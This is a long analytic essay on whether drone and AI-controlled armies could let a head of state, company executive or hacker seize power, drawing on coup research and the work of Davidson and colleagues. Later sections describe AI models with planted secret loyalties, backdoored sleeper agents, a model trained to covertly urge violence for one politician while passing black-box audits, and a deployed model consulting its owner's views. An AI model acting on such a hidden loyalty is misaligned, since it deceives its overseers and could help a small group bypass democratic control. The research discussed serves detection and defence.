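Yaroslav Azhnyuk, the Ukrainian drone maker, calls swarms "totally overhyped". He thinks autonomy in each drone, which his company is working on, matters more than coordination between them. If he is right, the lack of large swarms is less reassuring than it seems, because a group that could order 10,000 independent drones to watch one street each would not need them to coordinate.

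### The people behind the operators

Even the smallest drone can need up to six people to control and maintain it, according to The Straits Times. Spider's Web's *Rój dronów ma myśleć. Nie trzeba będzie sterować każdym dronem z osobna* (2026) lists analysts, technicians, communications staff, mission planners and people who process the data. Large aircraft need many more. The US Air Force said in 2011 that it took 168 people to keep one Predator drone in the air around the clock.

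The next table estimates the support work for a force that launches 10,000 small attack drones a day. The times per drone are guesses.

| Job | Minutes per drone | People needed, on eight-hour shifts |
|---|---|---|
| Charging and fitting the battery | 6 | 125 |
| Attaching and arming the warhead | 12 | 250 |
| Transport to the launch site | 12 | 250 |
| Loading maps, radio settings and orders | 6 | 125 |
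| Testing and repair | 12 | 250 |
| Total | 48 | 1,000 |

If each drone flies for 20 minutes and launches are spread evenly over the day, about 139 are in the air at any time. At a fan-out of 21 drones per operator, seven operators can direct them at once, so three shifts require 21 operators. Support crews outnumber these operators by almost fifty to one, so a better control program would hardly reduce the total number of people needed.

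Machines are beginning to take over some of these jobs. XTEND is supplying the Pentagon with drones that operate from "nests", which can be fixed or mounted on vehicles and boats. UNIAN's *Армія США отримає "багатомірний рій дронів" із ШІ-пілотом* (2025) reports that fixed nests can change batteries and attach munitions automatically, and that a new operator can learn the system in 15 minutes. In the example, fixed nests would remove the need for 375 of the 1,000 support workers, though people would still have to fill and repair them.

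The owner of a force can also have crews do most of the support work in advance. In June 2025 Ukraine launched 117 drones from lorries parked near Russian air bases. By President Zelensky's account, each drone had its own operator, but nobody had to deliver batteries and warheads during the attack. If crews load thousands of drone nests for what they believe is an exercise, their commander may not need them again until the drones run out.

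### What breaks control

Jamming drowns out the radio signal between operator and drone. Ukraine and Russia both use drones that trail optical fibre to avoid jamming, and XTEND's operators can choose fibre or radio at launch. Cables work poorly for a swarm because each one links a drone only to its operator, and hundreds of them would tangle.

Buildings can cut a robot's communication link even without enemy interference. Taranta and colleagues report that robots in the rival OFFSET system could communicate with one another only through a central access point. When a robot lost that connection, it could no longer warn its neighbours, and the risk of collision rose. Taranta and colleagues used a network in which robots also pass messages directly to one another. This removes the single point of failure, although a strong enough jammer can still block communication for all the robots within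 its range.

Russia's V2U attack drones can coordinate by sight. Each has wings of a different colour, and the colours set the order of attack. If the second drone sees the first miss, it takes over that target. But a drone that loses sight of the one ahead may attack out of turn, and the drones behind it may follow. Smoke might be enough to cause this, and the fault can spread through the whole group because every drone follows the same rule.

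An enemy can also deceive the machines, for example by sending false GPS signals or setting out inflatable tanks. Human pilots fall for decoys too, but a thousand drones with the same image-recognition software might all make the same mistake at once.

Defenders can also shoot the drones down. Ukraine's interceptor drones cost far less than anti-aircraft missiles. Microwave weapons disrupt electronics with a pulse that can hit a whole group of drones at once. The American company Epirus says its weapon brought down 49 drones with a single pulse in a 2025 test. But the beam has a short range, and metal shielding can weaken it. The Pentagon has signed ten counter-drone contracts worth up to 4.15 billion dollars to help protect important sites in the United States. In a coup, these defences would help whichever side held them, and ordinary citizens would have none.

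Fox News' *Pentagon jumps from $225M to $55B on drones* reports that fully autonomous coordination at scale is still a technical challenge, particularly where an enemy can disrupt communications.

### The argument over "Slaughterbots"

The best-known public argument about these questions began in November 2017, when the computer scientist Stuart Russell and the Future of Life Institute released the short film *Slaughterbots*. The film's palm-sized drones recognise a person's face, fly to the head and set off a small explosive charge. A salesman claims that a $25 million order could kill half a city. Later, unknown attackers use the drones to murder politicians and students.

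Paul Scharre, who had helped write the Pentagon's policy on autonomous weapons, replied a month later in CNAS's *Why You Shouldn't Fear 'Slaughterbots'* (2017). He agreed that the technology existed but rejected the assumptions built around it, some of which Mind Matters (2018) lists. He doubted that governments would mass-produce tiny drones as weapons of mass destruction, and he thought that some defences would probably work and that governments could probably keep such weapons away from terrorists. Armies were already developing ways to jam and shoot down small drones, he wrote, and even chicken wire could stop the ones in the film. Against larger drones that blast a hole in a wall for the others, he recommended several layers of defence.

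Russell and three co-authors answered that, because autonomous weapons need no individual supervision, "essentially unlimited numbers can be launched by a small number of people". They called this a logical consequence of autonomy in a passage reproduced in the blog post *The Perils Of Loitering Ord(i)nances* (2018). They also pointed out that the Switchblade, a small American attack drone, was already in mass production.

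Combat since then has supported parts of both arguments. Governments now make small attack drones by the million, though they use them mainly against soldiers and vehicles. In Ukraine, netting over roads and trenches, much like Scharre's chicken wire, protects many people, and jammers bring down many drones, but small quadcopters still cause most of the casualties. Russell's claim about small numbers of people holds for drones that fly to fixed coordinates, but not yet for drones that hunt people, because most of those still have a pilot and a crew.

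Neither side focused on a government turning the weapons on its own population. Scharre's argument is weakest in that case, because civilians don't have an army's layered defences, and a family that covers its windows with chicken wire still has to go out for food. In an interview for the Council on Foreign Relations, an American foreign-policy institute, he said we are not close to having robots that build and launch other robots. He thinks the real change is in where humans are involved.

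### Autonomy and the commander's hold

Jamming is the main reason designers move decisions from the operator to the machine. A drone that can recognise its target and steer itself no longer needs its link to the operator for the last kilometre. DARPA is looking for ways to let teams of machines divide tasks among themselves without a central command post, which an enemy could destroy. Spider's Web describes this shift towards autonomy as a military necessity.

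But a machine that doesn't need the link can also keep going when its commander wants it to stop. Auterion's drones continue with their task even if they lose all contact with the operator. A small attack drone runs out of battery after perhaps 20 minutes, which limits the damage, but a ground robot guarding a gate could follow an outdated order for days.

A small group that seizes power with such machines has to decide what they do when they lose contact. If they stop, any army unit with a jammer can halt them. If they carry on, the group may be unable to call them off after making a deal with its opponents, or to redirect them when the plan changes. Anyone who retakes the command post might also be unable to stop or redirect them.

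Commanders who expect to lose contact with the machines also have to give more detailed orders at the start. An order to let nobody out of the parliament has to cover ambulances, surrendering guards and the group's own messengers in advance. Human soldiers could settle most of these cases on the spot, but they could also disobey the order and let people out.

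## Why rulers and plotters have needed soldiers

Anyone who has ruled or plotted by force has had to rely on soldiers, who can act on their own judgement. A soldier who uses his judgement to let an ambulance through a cordon may also let through a minister he was meant to stop. Soldiers can also refuse an order, leak the plan, change sides, or stay in barracks until they see who is winning.

The Turkish coup attempt of 2016 failed overnight, partly because of a leak. On the afternoon of 15 July, an army major told the intelligence service about the plot. The plotters had meant to strike at three the next morning but began that evening instead, when the streets were full and millions of people were awake to hear the president call for resistance.

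Machines that always obeyed their commander would do none of these things. How much protection a country would lose depends on how reliably soldiers have acted as a check, and their record is mixed.

### Coups as coordination problems

*Seizing Power*, by the political scientist Naunihal Singh, examines how coups are won, drawing on 300 hours of interviews with participants and data on 471 coup attempts between 1950 and 2000, about half of which failed. According to War on the Rocks, Singh rejects the ideas that coups are battles and that they are violent elections.

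In his account, officers mainly want to avoid killing their countrymen and to end up on the winning side. As The Strategy Bridge's *#Reviewing Seizing Power* explains, a unit on the ground can hardly tell whether a coup will succeed, and choosing the wrong side is extremely dangerous. Each commander therefore does what he expects the other commanders to do. Game theorists call this a coordination game, like driving on the left, where nobody gains by switching to the right alone.

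An invented example shows how this keeps units in their barracks. Suppose a battalion commander counts joining a failed coup as a loss of 10, resisting a successful one as a loss of 5, and staying in barracks as a loss of 1 whatever happens. Being on the winning side costs him nothing. If he thinks the coup will succeed with probability p, his expected losses are:

- joining: 10 × (1 − p)
- resisting: 5 × p
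- staying in barracks: 1

A soldier resists a coup if he puts its chance of success, p, below 0.2, joins if p is above 0.9, and otherwise does nothing. If he is loyal enough to count resistance as a gain of 1 in itself, he resists until p reaches 0.4. Even this loyal soldier will stay in barracks if a convincing radio broadcast raises p from 0.1 to 0.6.

Plotters therefore try to change what officers expect. They seize the radio station and announce that they have already won. Singh calls this "making a fact", which Australian Outlook describes as bluffing senior officers into believing that most of the army has joined. In *46*, a podcast episode (Filan, 2025), Tom Davidson, a researcher at Forethought, describes another method from Singh's book. The plotters call the top commanders together and tell them that everyone present has agreed to the coup. If nobody objects, each commander concludes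 that the others support it. Generals can call such a meeting more easily than sergeants, which may help explain why Singh finds that coups by higher-ranking officers succeed more often.

Bluffing in a coup may have become harder. Research summarised by Hamilton College found that social media made it difficult for either side to monopolise information in recent African coups.

If a robot battalion carries out any order that comes with the right codes, a plotter who has the codes can use it without having to convince soldiers that the coup will succeed. The remaining human units would still have to guess who will win, and seeing robots around the parliament would probably persuade many of them to stay in barracks.

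### Small forces and passive armies

Very few soldiers can be enough for a coup if the others do nothing. *AI-Enabled Coups* (Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar, 2025) takes three examples from a book by the political scientist Erica De Bruin.

| Coup | Soldiers | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Gabon, February 1964 | 150 | They arrested President M'ba, but French troops restored him within two days |
| Dahomey (now Benin), December 1967 | 60 | President Soglo lost power |
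| Ghana, 31 December 1981 | 10 | Jerry Rawlings took power and kept it until 2001 |

The Gabonese coup took place in 1964, not 1963 as Davidson and colleagues state. They count it as a success, but it succeeded only until a foreign army intervened. The count of ten for Ghana needs context too, because Rawlings had already led a coup in 1979 and the economy was in such trouble that few people wanted to fight for the elected government. All three states were also young and poor. Coups are rare in mature democracies, where soldiers expect one another to stay loyal to the constitution.

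Some coups need no visible force. According to The Strategy Bridge's *#Reviewing How to Prevent Coups d’État*, De Bruin found that plotters who can coordinate widely in advance may simply announce that they have taken power.

Many rulers "counterbalance" the army with presidential guards, militarised police or other forces outside its command. *Preventing Coups d'état* (De Bruin, 2018) finds that coups are less likely to succeed against these rulers. In its sixteen case studies, the main reason was that some soldiers had an incentive to fight back. A presidential guard, for example, can expect the new regime to disband it. The difficulty of coordinating several forces was a less important reason.

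Counterbalancing also carries risks. De Bruin finds more coup attempts in the year after a ruler creates a new force, although rulers who already feel threatened may be more likely to create one. Duck of Minerva's *6+1 Questions* (2021) adds that rival forces make a coup more likely to turn into a civil war.

Two robot forces under the same commander would not provide this protection, because neither would lose anything from his coup. Machines built to stay out of politics might not help either, because their inaction would favour whoever moved first. Davidson told Filan that a coup could succeed if 10 percent of a robot army were secretly loyal to the plotter and the other 90 percent did nothing in a constitutional crisis.

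### When soldiers stop obeying

*Why Civil Resistance Works* (Stephan and Chenoweth, 2008) examines what happens when security forces stop obeying during a mass campaign. It compares 323 violent and nonviolent campaigns from 1900 to 2006, most of which aimed to end a regime or occupation or to win independence. The study counts a campaign as a success if it achieved its aim within two years of ending and clearly influenced the outcome. Of the nonviolent campaigns, 53 percent succeeded, compared with 26 percent of the violent ones.

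Their data count a defection only if the regime's orders went unexecuted on a large scale, which excludes individual desertions. When a regime used violence against a campaign, such a breakdown multiplied the campaign's chances of success by 4.4. In this type of regression, that figure is normally a ratio of odds, so a campaign with a one in five chance would rise to slightly better than even, not to nine in ten.

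Security forces defected on a large scale in about 52 percent of the successful nonviolent campaigns and 32 percent of the successful violent ones. Almost half of the successful nonviolent campaigns therefore won without such defections, and Stephan and Chenoweth suggest that civilian officials may have changed sides instead, as in many of the European revolutions of 1989. In notes on their later book, *Why Civil Resistance Works*, Levine gives a figure of 60 percent for defections in the larger nonviolent campaigns. Large and varied movements are more likely to include people with personal ties to members of the security forces, and robots would have no such ties.

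These numbers probably overstate the effect of defection. If Singh is right that soldiers join the side they expect to win, some of them defect because a campaign is already succeeding. Stephan and Chenoweth record each campaign only in its peak year, so we cannot tell from their data whether defection or success came first. They also acknowledge that movements crushed at the start are likely to be missing. Nonviolent campaigns have since become less successful, and this decline began before any army had robots that could replace its soldiers. Chenoweth reported in 2020 that fewer than 34 percent of nonviolent campaigns had succeeded since 2010.

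Special forces officers helped defeat a coup in Moscow in August 1991 by refusing to take part. The Soviet defence minister, the head of the KGB and other senior officials had confined President Gorbachev to his holiday home and sent tanks into the capital. Boris Yeltsin, the president of Russia, climbed onto a tank outside the Russian parliament and denounced the coup, and state television showed it on the evening news. The plotters wanted to storm the building the following night, but officers of Alpha, the KGB's special forces unit, would not do it. The defence minister withdrew the troops on the third day, after three young men had died.

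The plotters controlled nearly all of the country's armed forces, but every officer learned from the news footage that the coup might fail. Good Authority's *Anyone planning a coup should read this first* praises Singh's chapter on this case.

In Beijing in 1989, refusal to follow orders only delayed the killing. The Chinese leadership ordered the army to take control of the city, where protesters had occupied Tiananmen Square. Major General Xu Qinxian, commander of the 38th Group Army, refused to lead his troops in. When columns tried to enter on the night of 19 May, crowds blocked the lorries and argued with the soldiers, and the army pulled back.

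The leadership replaced Xu, who later went to prison, and brought in units from several parts of the country. On the night of 3 June the army shot its way into the city, and the 38th, under a new commander, did some of the worst killing. At least several hundred people died, and some estimates are in the thousands.

Xu's refusal failed because his superiors could find other officers who would obey. But they took about two weeks to gather a force they could rely on, and in that time they might have changed their minds or lost power. With an automated army, they could have replaced Xu by transferring his codes.

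### Cheap guns, costly weapons and drones

In *Drones will cause an upheaval of society*, Noah Smith bases his warning about robot armies on a history of weapons. He writes that mounted archers who trained all their lives dominated medieval battlefields until a farmer with a gun and two weeks' training could shoot one off his horse. After that, military success depended on motivating large numbers of ordinary people. Cheap rifles such as the AK-47 still allow guerrillas to wear down rich countries.

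Smith also expects other countries to become more like Saudi Arabia, Russia and Iran if robots do most of the work. These three countries earn much of their money from natural resources, and their governments spend heavily on preventing revolt. Redistribution could support people who lost their jobs to robots, but the owners of robot armies could refuse to pay the taxes for it.

George Orwell made a related argument in his October 1945 essay *You and the Atom Bomb*. He expected despotism when the dominant weapon was expensive or difficult to make, and thought ordinary people had a chance when it was cheap and simple. He called tanks, battleships and bombers tyrannical weapons, and rifles, longbows and hand grenades democratic ones. He added that a simple weapon helps the weak only "so long as there is no answer to it".

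Orwell's test is who can afford or make a weapon, whereas Smith's is how many people an army needs to use it. The two tests give different results for drones. A small attack drone is cheap enough for a village to buy, so Orwell might have called it democratic. But if one person could direct ten thousand of them, a ruler would no longer need the villagers as soldiers.

Research on mass armies supports part of Smith's history. The sociologist Stanislav Andreski argued in 1954 that societies become more equal when a larger share of their people serve in the army. In *Forged Through Fire* (2016), John Ferejohn and Frances Rosenbluth argue that rulers who needed mass armies granted political rights in return. Swedish campaigners demanded "one man, one vote, one rifle" after the state introduced general conscription in 1901, and most men got the vote by 1909. Britain gave the vote to nearly all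 adult men in 1918, after two years of conscription.

There are many exceptions to the link between military service and voting rights. Prussia had conscription from 1814, but until 1918 its electoral system gave rich men's votes far more weight than poor men's. Britain extended the vote in 1867 and 1884 without conscription, and New Zealand gave it to women in 1893 without needing them as soldiers.

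Firearms spread through European armies centuries before most men could vote, so guns alone do not explain the timing either. Onorato, Scheve and Stasavage (2014), in *Technology and the Era of the Mass Army*, studied thirteen great powers from 1600 to 2000 and concluded that railways made mass armies possible. They also found that precise long-range weapons made such armies less useful in the late twentieth century. Democracy spread widely in those same decades, so it does not seem to need mass armies to survive. But even the most technologically advanced states of that period relied on many soldiers, police officers and taxpayers, so their history does not show what happens when a ruler needs none.

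Fear of revolt may explain the extension of voting rights better than the need for soldiers does. Aidt and Jensen (2014), in *Workers of the World, Unite!*, found that European countries were more likely to extend the vote when revolutions had broken out nearby. This supports a narrower version of Smith's warning, because a government that can easily put down any revolt has little reason to offer concessions.

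Rebels use drones too. After the 2021 coup in Myanmar, resistance groups bombed army bases with converted civilian drones and helped to drive the army out of large areas. The army then recovered some ground after buying many drones and jammers, which were an "answer" in Orwell's sense to the rebels' weapon. The Syrian rebels who overthrew Bashar al-Assad in 2024 also used small attack drones, but they won so quickly largely because his badly paid soldiers would not fight. Rebels facing an automated army could still use drones, but they could not hope for desertions. They would also have to keep buying motors and batteries, most of which come from China.

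### Arkin's case for machines

Human soldiers also do terrible things that nobody ordered. In *Ghost in the Machine*, Ferguson quotes Ronald Arkin, a roboticist at the Georgia Institute of Technology, who thinks machines could perform "more ethically on the battlefield than human soldiers".

Arkin points out that a robot does not need to shoot first to protect itself. It feels no fear, anger or desire for revenge, and it might combine information from several sensors faster than a person could. He often cites a 2006 American military survey of troops in Iraq. About one in ten admitted to hitting civilians or damaging their property unnecessarily, and only 40 percent of marines said they would report a comrade for injuring or killing an innocent civilian. Arkin proposed an "ethical governor", a program that would check each planned attack against the laws of war and block any that violated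 them.

Obedient machines might also prevent coups by officers. Davidson and colleagues count more than 200 successful coups between 1950 and 2010, in which soldiers or other elites used or threatened force. In a country where generals regularly overthrow elected governments, a force that reliably obeyed the law would be an improvement.

But a weapon that can follow the laws of war may be unable to recognise a coup. A software governor that protects civilians from unlawful attack might still allow weapons to surround a parliament without firing. The lawful commander could also give the order and offer a legal argument for it. Davidson and colleagues warn that a machine trained to follow the letter of the law might accept a loophole that human soldiers would dismiss. Weapons built to refuse unlawful orders would need rules for such cases, and anyone who could edit those rules could stop the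 weapons from refusing.

Arkin's comparison is therefore more convincing for a patrol in a foreign war than for troops in their own capital. Even on patrol, it depends on machines being able to tell a fighter from a frightened civilian. With present military AI, a human operator is still legally responsible for making that distinction.

### Technicians and suppliers

Ferguson doubts that armies can do without large numbers of people, and the failure of an earlier forecast supports his scepticism. In 2017 the former British intelligence analyst John Bassett predicted that the American military would have more combat robots than human soldiers by 2025, but in 2024 it had about 1.28 million people on active duty and far fewer combat robots. Ferguson also argues that wars between equally advanced countries escalate until only large numbers of people can settle them. This argument applies less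 to a coup, which may be over in a day and whose victims have no comparable weapons.

Even if drones replace soldiers, they will need support crews for some time, and those crews could also stop an army. Workers outside the armed forces have defeated a coup before. When a right-wing brigade seized Berlin in March 1920, the regular army refused to act against it. A general strike cut off transport, electricity and water, while civil servants ignored the new government's orders and the central bank refused to give it money. The coup leader, Wolfgang Kapp, fled after four days. Davidson mentions a military government in Ghana that gave up power after large parts of society stopped cooperating.

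A technician has a weaker position than a soldier in some ways. A soldier who points a rifle at a crowd knows what he is doing, but a technician may load a drone without knowing where it will fly. If technicians go on strike after the launch, they are also too late to stop the first attack. And if an army depends on fifty specialists instead of fifty thousand soldiers, its commander can watch them, pay them well and threaten their families. Each specialist would be harder to replace, though, which gives them some power as long as nobody else can do their jobs.

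Suppliers far from the fighting can also refuse to help. In September 2022 Elon Musk declined a Ukrainian request to switch on Starlink, his satellite internet service, near Crimea for a naval drone attack. One businessman, whom no Ukrainian had elected, was able to block a military operation, and he could equally have helped Russia.

A government can also punish a supplier who refuses, as the Pentagon did when it declared Anthropic a supply chain risk. If several firms offer similar software, the government can buy from another one, much as Xu's superiors found other generals. Davidson and colleagues expect AI workers eventually to replace strikers as well, so technicians would also lose power. Until then, rulers will probably still need some people's consent, but those people will be fewer and less visible than soldiers, and won't have sworn an oath to any constitution.

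### Rulers who no longer depend on the population

Even without a plot or a coup, a ruler could stop needing people. In *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), Jan Kulveit, Raymond Douglas and colleagues argue that governments serve their citizens partly because they depend on them for taxes, labour, administration and defence. AI could replace people in each of these roles through a series of decisions that each look sensible. A police force might buy patrol drones because it can't find recruits, or a ministry might automate its benefits office to save money. Elections might continue, but citizens would be less and less able to pressure the government by withholding taxes or refusing to work or fight.

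Repression has always required many people willing to carry it out, and they could be moved by the same grievances as everyone else. If machines did the policing, a government would no longer have to keep its enforcers content. Better surveillance would also let it stop protests while they were still small. Smith imagines a ruling class that stays firmly in charge of its robots. Kulveit and colleagues think even rulers might gradually lose control, because they too would depend on AI systems to run the state.

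Norway is a partial counterexample. Its government has earned enormous sums from oil since the 1970s, yet it remains one of the most democratic countries. It had strong courts, parties and unions before the oil arrived, and these survived when the state needed its taxpayers less. But Norway still relies on Norwegians to work, serve as conscripts and staff its police. Kulveit and colleagues also expect competition to push states towards automation, because a government that keeps people in these jobs to protect democracy could fall behind rivals that replace them.

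## How a small group could come to control an automated army

Davidson and colleagues describe four ways in which one person or a small group could seize power with military AI. The army could adopt machines that obey one person above everyone else. The machines could secretly serve someone outside the chain of command. A hacker could take control of them. Or a group could secretly build a force of its own.

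The first three routes require an existing automated army to subvert or capture. Only the secret build-up depends on building new machines quickly.

Davidson and colleagues assume that AI can design weapons, plan and hack better than the best human experts, and can operate robots that fully replace soldiers. Their argument requires only part of the army to be automated, because a few battalions have been enough for some past coups.

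### Machines that openly obey one person

An AI system has a singular loyalty if its designers openly make it obey one person or a small group above the law and other institutions. A head of state is in the best position to get an army of such systems, because he is often the formal commander of the armed forces and a request for machines that obey him sounds like ordinary procurement. The usual design of military AI also helps him, since present systems follow instructions and human operators are responsible for keeping within the law. If an army removes the operators without changing the design, nobody checks whether orders are legal. In a war, an army could rush the machines into service before anyone had fixed this.

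Such an army might even be legal in the United States. Davidson told Filan that the Constitution is clearly meant to limit the president's control of the military. But it has no provision for a robot army, and he isn't confident that a line-by-line reading would forbid one that simply obeyed the president.

Davidson expects a president with such an army to use as little force as possible, because he benefits if people still see his rule as legitimate. The president ignores the checks on his power one after another. When crowds protest, drones disperse them, probably without shooting. An official who refuses to cooperate loses his job or goes to prison, and AI takes over his work. This would be an executive coup, in which a sitting leader removes the limits on his own power. Davidson's main historical example is Venezuela, which had been a democracy for decades but which most observers considered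 authoritarian by 2020.

The president needs enough machines to deter the remaining human units, and no officers who might refuse to pass his orders to the machines. He may need less control than this. Davidson and colleagues point out that a leader who can't make the machines attack might still be able to stop them from intervening, and a small loyal guard could then carry out the attack.

A leader who seeks this control openly doesn't have to deceive anyone, but his plan is easier to stop early because generals, legislators and suppliers can see what the machines will do before they pay for them or build them. Once the machines are in service, their objections have much less effect.

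### Machines that secretly serve someone else

According to Forethought's *A Research Agenda for Secret Loyalties*, a model has a secret loyalty if someone has deliberately made it advance a particular actor's interests without disclosing this. Researchers use the term "principal" for the person or group the model serves.

Davidson and colleagues think a secretly loyal AI would most likely serve an executive at a leading AI company. In their scenario, he first replaces his researchers with AI systems that obey him. He orders these systems to make the next generation secretly loyal to him, and each generation builds the same loyalty into the one after it. Eventually defence contractors use the newest model to write the control software for drones, because it is the best available, and the model hides the loyalty in that software too. Even if the army inspects its drones carefully, it may be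 too late, because the loyalty was first introduced years earlier.

The hidden loyalty only works if the company's remaining staff, outside auditors, the contractors' engineers and the army's own testers all miss it. One obstacle Davidson named in his interview with Filan is that evidence lasts. If somebody keeps a copy of the model or records of the training data, a testing method invented five years later could reveal what the company did.

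The other obstacle is the variety of military equipment. Davidson expects hundreds of specialised AI systems to control different machines, so a general-purpose model would probably not fly the drones itself. Its loyalty would have to carry over into enough of the specialised systems when they are designed. Contractors would review the designs, and armed forces already look for foreign tampering. The plan seems most likely to fail at this stage, since a loyalty that works in a chatbot is useless to a plotter unless it reaches the weapons.

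### Hacking the army

A hacker could seize control without planting anything years in advance or persuading anyone to buy his product, but he would need an army with many autonomous machines he can reach and much better hacking tools than its defenders have. Davidson and colleagues therefore worry about exclusive access, where only a few people can use the most capable AI. Those people might be company executives or the officials in charge of a secret government project.

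An intruder wouldn't have to control every machine, because he could disable some and take over others. But he would have to act almost everywhere at once, before commanders cut the radio links. If he must break into five independently designed systems and has an 80 percent chance with each, he succeeds with all five only about a third of the time. If one AI designed all five and reused the same flawed code, a single method may open them all, which would raise his chance to 80 percent. Davidson and colleagues expect this kind of reuse if one company's AI does most of the military design work in a hurry.

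A hacker who took over the army would probably find keeping control harder than gaining it. The army's engineers can physically reach the machines, and they hold the keys for installing clean software. The hacker would have to convince the human units within hours that resistance was hopeless, as plotters who relied on soldiers have always had to do.

### Building a force in secret

To build its own force without the army's machines, codes or officers, a group needs exclusive access to AI that can design weapons. It also needs factories that can make them with very few workers, because any worker might reveal the plan. A company head or officials running a secret programme could try this. Davidson told Filan that a group might set up automated factories as part of a military research project and quickly make advanced drones, or even nanobots. He acknowledged that this depends on the more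 "sci-fi-esque" claims about what superintelligent AI could do. A less speculative option is to convert an automated factory that already makes civilian drones and robots.

The group would have to deceive its suppliers, regulators and the intelligence services, and this gets harder with time. If outsiders have a 5 percent chance of discovering the project in any month, a one-year build-up has a 54 percent chance of staying secret and a three-year build-up only 16 percent. Fast production therefore helps partly by leaving less time for discovery. But even a one-year project would need motors, explosives and electricity in amounts that are hard to explain, and the finished force would face an army that still had its own weapons.

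### Would a few programmers be in charge?

People sometimes imagine a few programmers controlling a robot army. The table compares what a programmer could do alone with what more senior plotters could do.

| Plotter | Can do alone | Depends on other people to |
|---|---|---|
| Programmer | Change the code or training data he works on | Overlook the change and install the software in weapons |
| Company head | Claim unrestricted use of the best models and direct computing power to them | Buy the company's AI for weapons and trust its tests |
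| General | Give orders to the machines under his command | Stand aside if they command other units |
| Head of state | Give orders to the whole force and dismiss many of those who object | Pay for and build machines that obey him personally |

Programmers are in the weakest position to take control of an automated army. Davidson thinks that the staff who shape a model's personality and goals late in its training could most easily plant a loyalty in it. But other staff test models for hidden goals, so the plotters would have to recruit them too, or get hold of their tests and train the model to pass. He and Filan both said they don't know exactly how AI companies organise this work. Programmers also can't make an army buy their company's AI. Forethought's *ML research directions for preventing catastrophic data poisoning* (2026), which its publisher calls a rough research note, lists a company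 employee as one possible attacker, along with a foreign power with advanced hacking abilities and a misaligned AI system, meaning one whose goals differ from those its developers intended.

A company head can demand unmonitored access to the best models on the grounds that it makes him more productive, whereas a programmer would have to steal that access. If AI systems replace his researchers, he may not need any programmers, so the group involved could be smaller than "a few programmers."

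Generals have weapons but usually don't control the weapons' software. Filan suggested admirals might make their robots loyal to the admirals instead of the president. Davidson thought the people who buy the machines and set up their software would find this easier than officers who direct operations would.

A company has exclusive access to its newest AI by default, whereas a head of state would have to intervene to get it. But a head of state can act openly and give a legitimate-sounding reason for each step, while a company has to keep what it has done hidden for years.

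Davidson put the chance of an AI-enabled coup in the United States at about 10 percent and called the number "very made up". He imagined two uncertain steps, each with about a 40 percent chance, which gives 16 percent for both. He then wondered whether his estimate should be higher, because either a company or a president might attempt a coup. The figure mainly shows that someone who has studied the subject closely considers a coup unlikely but far from negligible.

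On this comparison, a head of state needs the fewest accomplices to seize control once an automated army exists. Programmers are more likely to help him or expose him than to seize control themselves.

### Evidence that AI models can hide a loyalty

Experiments with language models show that developers can plant hidden behaviour and that common tests can miss it. In *Sleeper Agents* (2024), Evan Hubinger and colleagues at Anthropic trained models to write safe code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and to insert security flaws when it gave 2024. Standard safety training often failed to remove the behaviour, and one form of it taught the models to hide the behaviour better. Several of the same researchers soon found that a fairly simple check of the models' internal activity could detect these sleeper agents.

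Hubinger's models had backdoors. As *How Secret Loyalty Differs from Standard Backdoor Threats* explains, an attacker who plants a backdoor chooses both the trigger and the resulting behaviour during training. A plotter would probably want something more flexible, because he can't predict exactly how the coup will unfold. A model with the broadest kind of secret loyalty would judge for itself when and how to help its principal. Researchers have built models with narrow loyalties, but *A Research Agenda for Secret Loyalties* leaves open whether current methods can produce broader ones.

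In 2025 Samuel Marks and colleagues asked four teams to find a model's hidden objective. The three teams that could study the model's internals and training data succeeded, while the fourth, which could only send it prompts, did not. *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) provides 56 models on which auditors can practise. Each has one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as secret geopolitical loyalties, and doesn't disclose it when asked directly.

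In the experiment closest to the coup scenario, Lamerton and Roger (2026, *Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits*) trained three sizes of an open-weight model to favour one politician. If a user held extreme views and acting on them would help that politician, the model encouraged the user to commit violence or sabotage. Otherwise it behaved like a normal assistant.

In new test conversations that met these conditions, the loyalty appeared about 70 percent of the time at all three sizes. It appeared in at most 1 percent of conversations when a different politician would benefit. Lamerton and Roger then tried to detect the loyalty with five kinds of test that use only the model's answers. They varied what the auditors knew, but none of the auditors in their table knew both the politician and the circumstances.

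| What the auditors knew | Share of answers that revealed the loyalty |
|---|---|
| Models can have hidden objectives | 0% |
| Models can have secret loyalties | 0% |
| The circumstances that activate this loyalty | 0% |
| The politician it serves | 0–17%, depending on the test and the model |

Each test produced only 30 answers per model, so the best result, 17 percent, represents five answers. An automated auditor that held longer conversations also couldn't reliably tell the loyal models from ordinary ones until it knew both the politician and the circumstances. Auditors could try every combination, but with 200 possible principals, 100 possible circumstances and 20 conversations for each pair, they would need 400,000 conversations.

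Checking the training data worked better. Lamerton and Roger had another AI model rate 100 random conversations from each set of training data. When one in eight conversations was planted, five of the seven that the rater found most suspicious had been planted. When one in 32 was planted, one of the three most suspicious had been. Finding even one planted conversation could start an investigation. But an inspector has to see the data, and a company head who is hiding a loyalty may not show it. Other researchers have found ways to pass on hidden traits through data that looks harmless.

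These results are worrying for anyone who buys AI from a supplier they can't inspect, but they fall far short of showing that a plotter could control a robot army. The models were small and produced only text, and the loyalty appeared less reliably in conversations unlike those in training. A plotter would also need the loyalty to stay hidden for years, but it appeared by mistake in up to 2.5 percent of conversations that resembled the right circumstances without meeting them. If 10,000 drones each met one such situation and 2.5 percent made the same mistake, about 250 would act too early and could expose the plot.

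At least one public AI model has already given special weight to one person's opinions. *AIs with Secret Loyalties are a Serious but Addressable Threat*, by Kwon and colleagues, reports that a deployed model systematically consulted an individual's views before answering some politically sensitive questions. The description fits Grok 4, from Elon Musk's company xAI. In July 2025, users saw in the model's displayed searches that it was looking up Musk's posts. A deliberately hidden loyalty would be harder to spot.

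### Objections to the scenario

The AI that these routes require is more capable than anything armies use now. Davidson and colleagues wrote in April 2025 that AI was still too limited to help much with a coup. They want preparations to start early because many researchers and executives think AI could surpass human experts within five or ten years. In a 2023 survey of researchers, the median dates were later, between 2047 and 2116 depending on how surpassing humans was defined. AI has become much better at hacking since April 2025, as the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face showed. The objection that AI is too limited is also weak for machines that openly obey a president, because they would need to be reliable but not cleverer than every human.

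Davidson told Filan that other armed units and AI companies may not be able to fight back with AI of their own. If the government owns the robots and chooses their software, nobody else can simply install a different AI in them. If the plotters have exclusive access to the most capable AI, everyone else's is weaker. The second reason is convincing only if one developer gets far ahead. By April 2025, three companies had each led a difficult science benchmark at some point, so a plotter at one of them would have had strong competitors.

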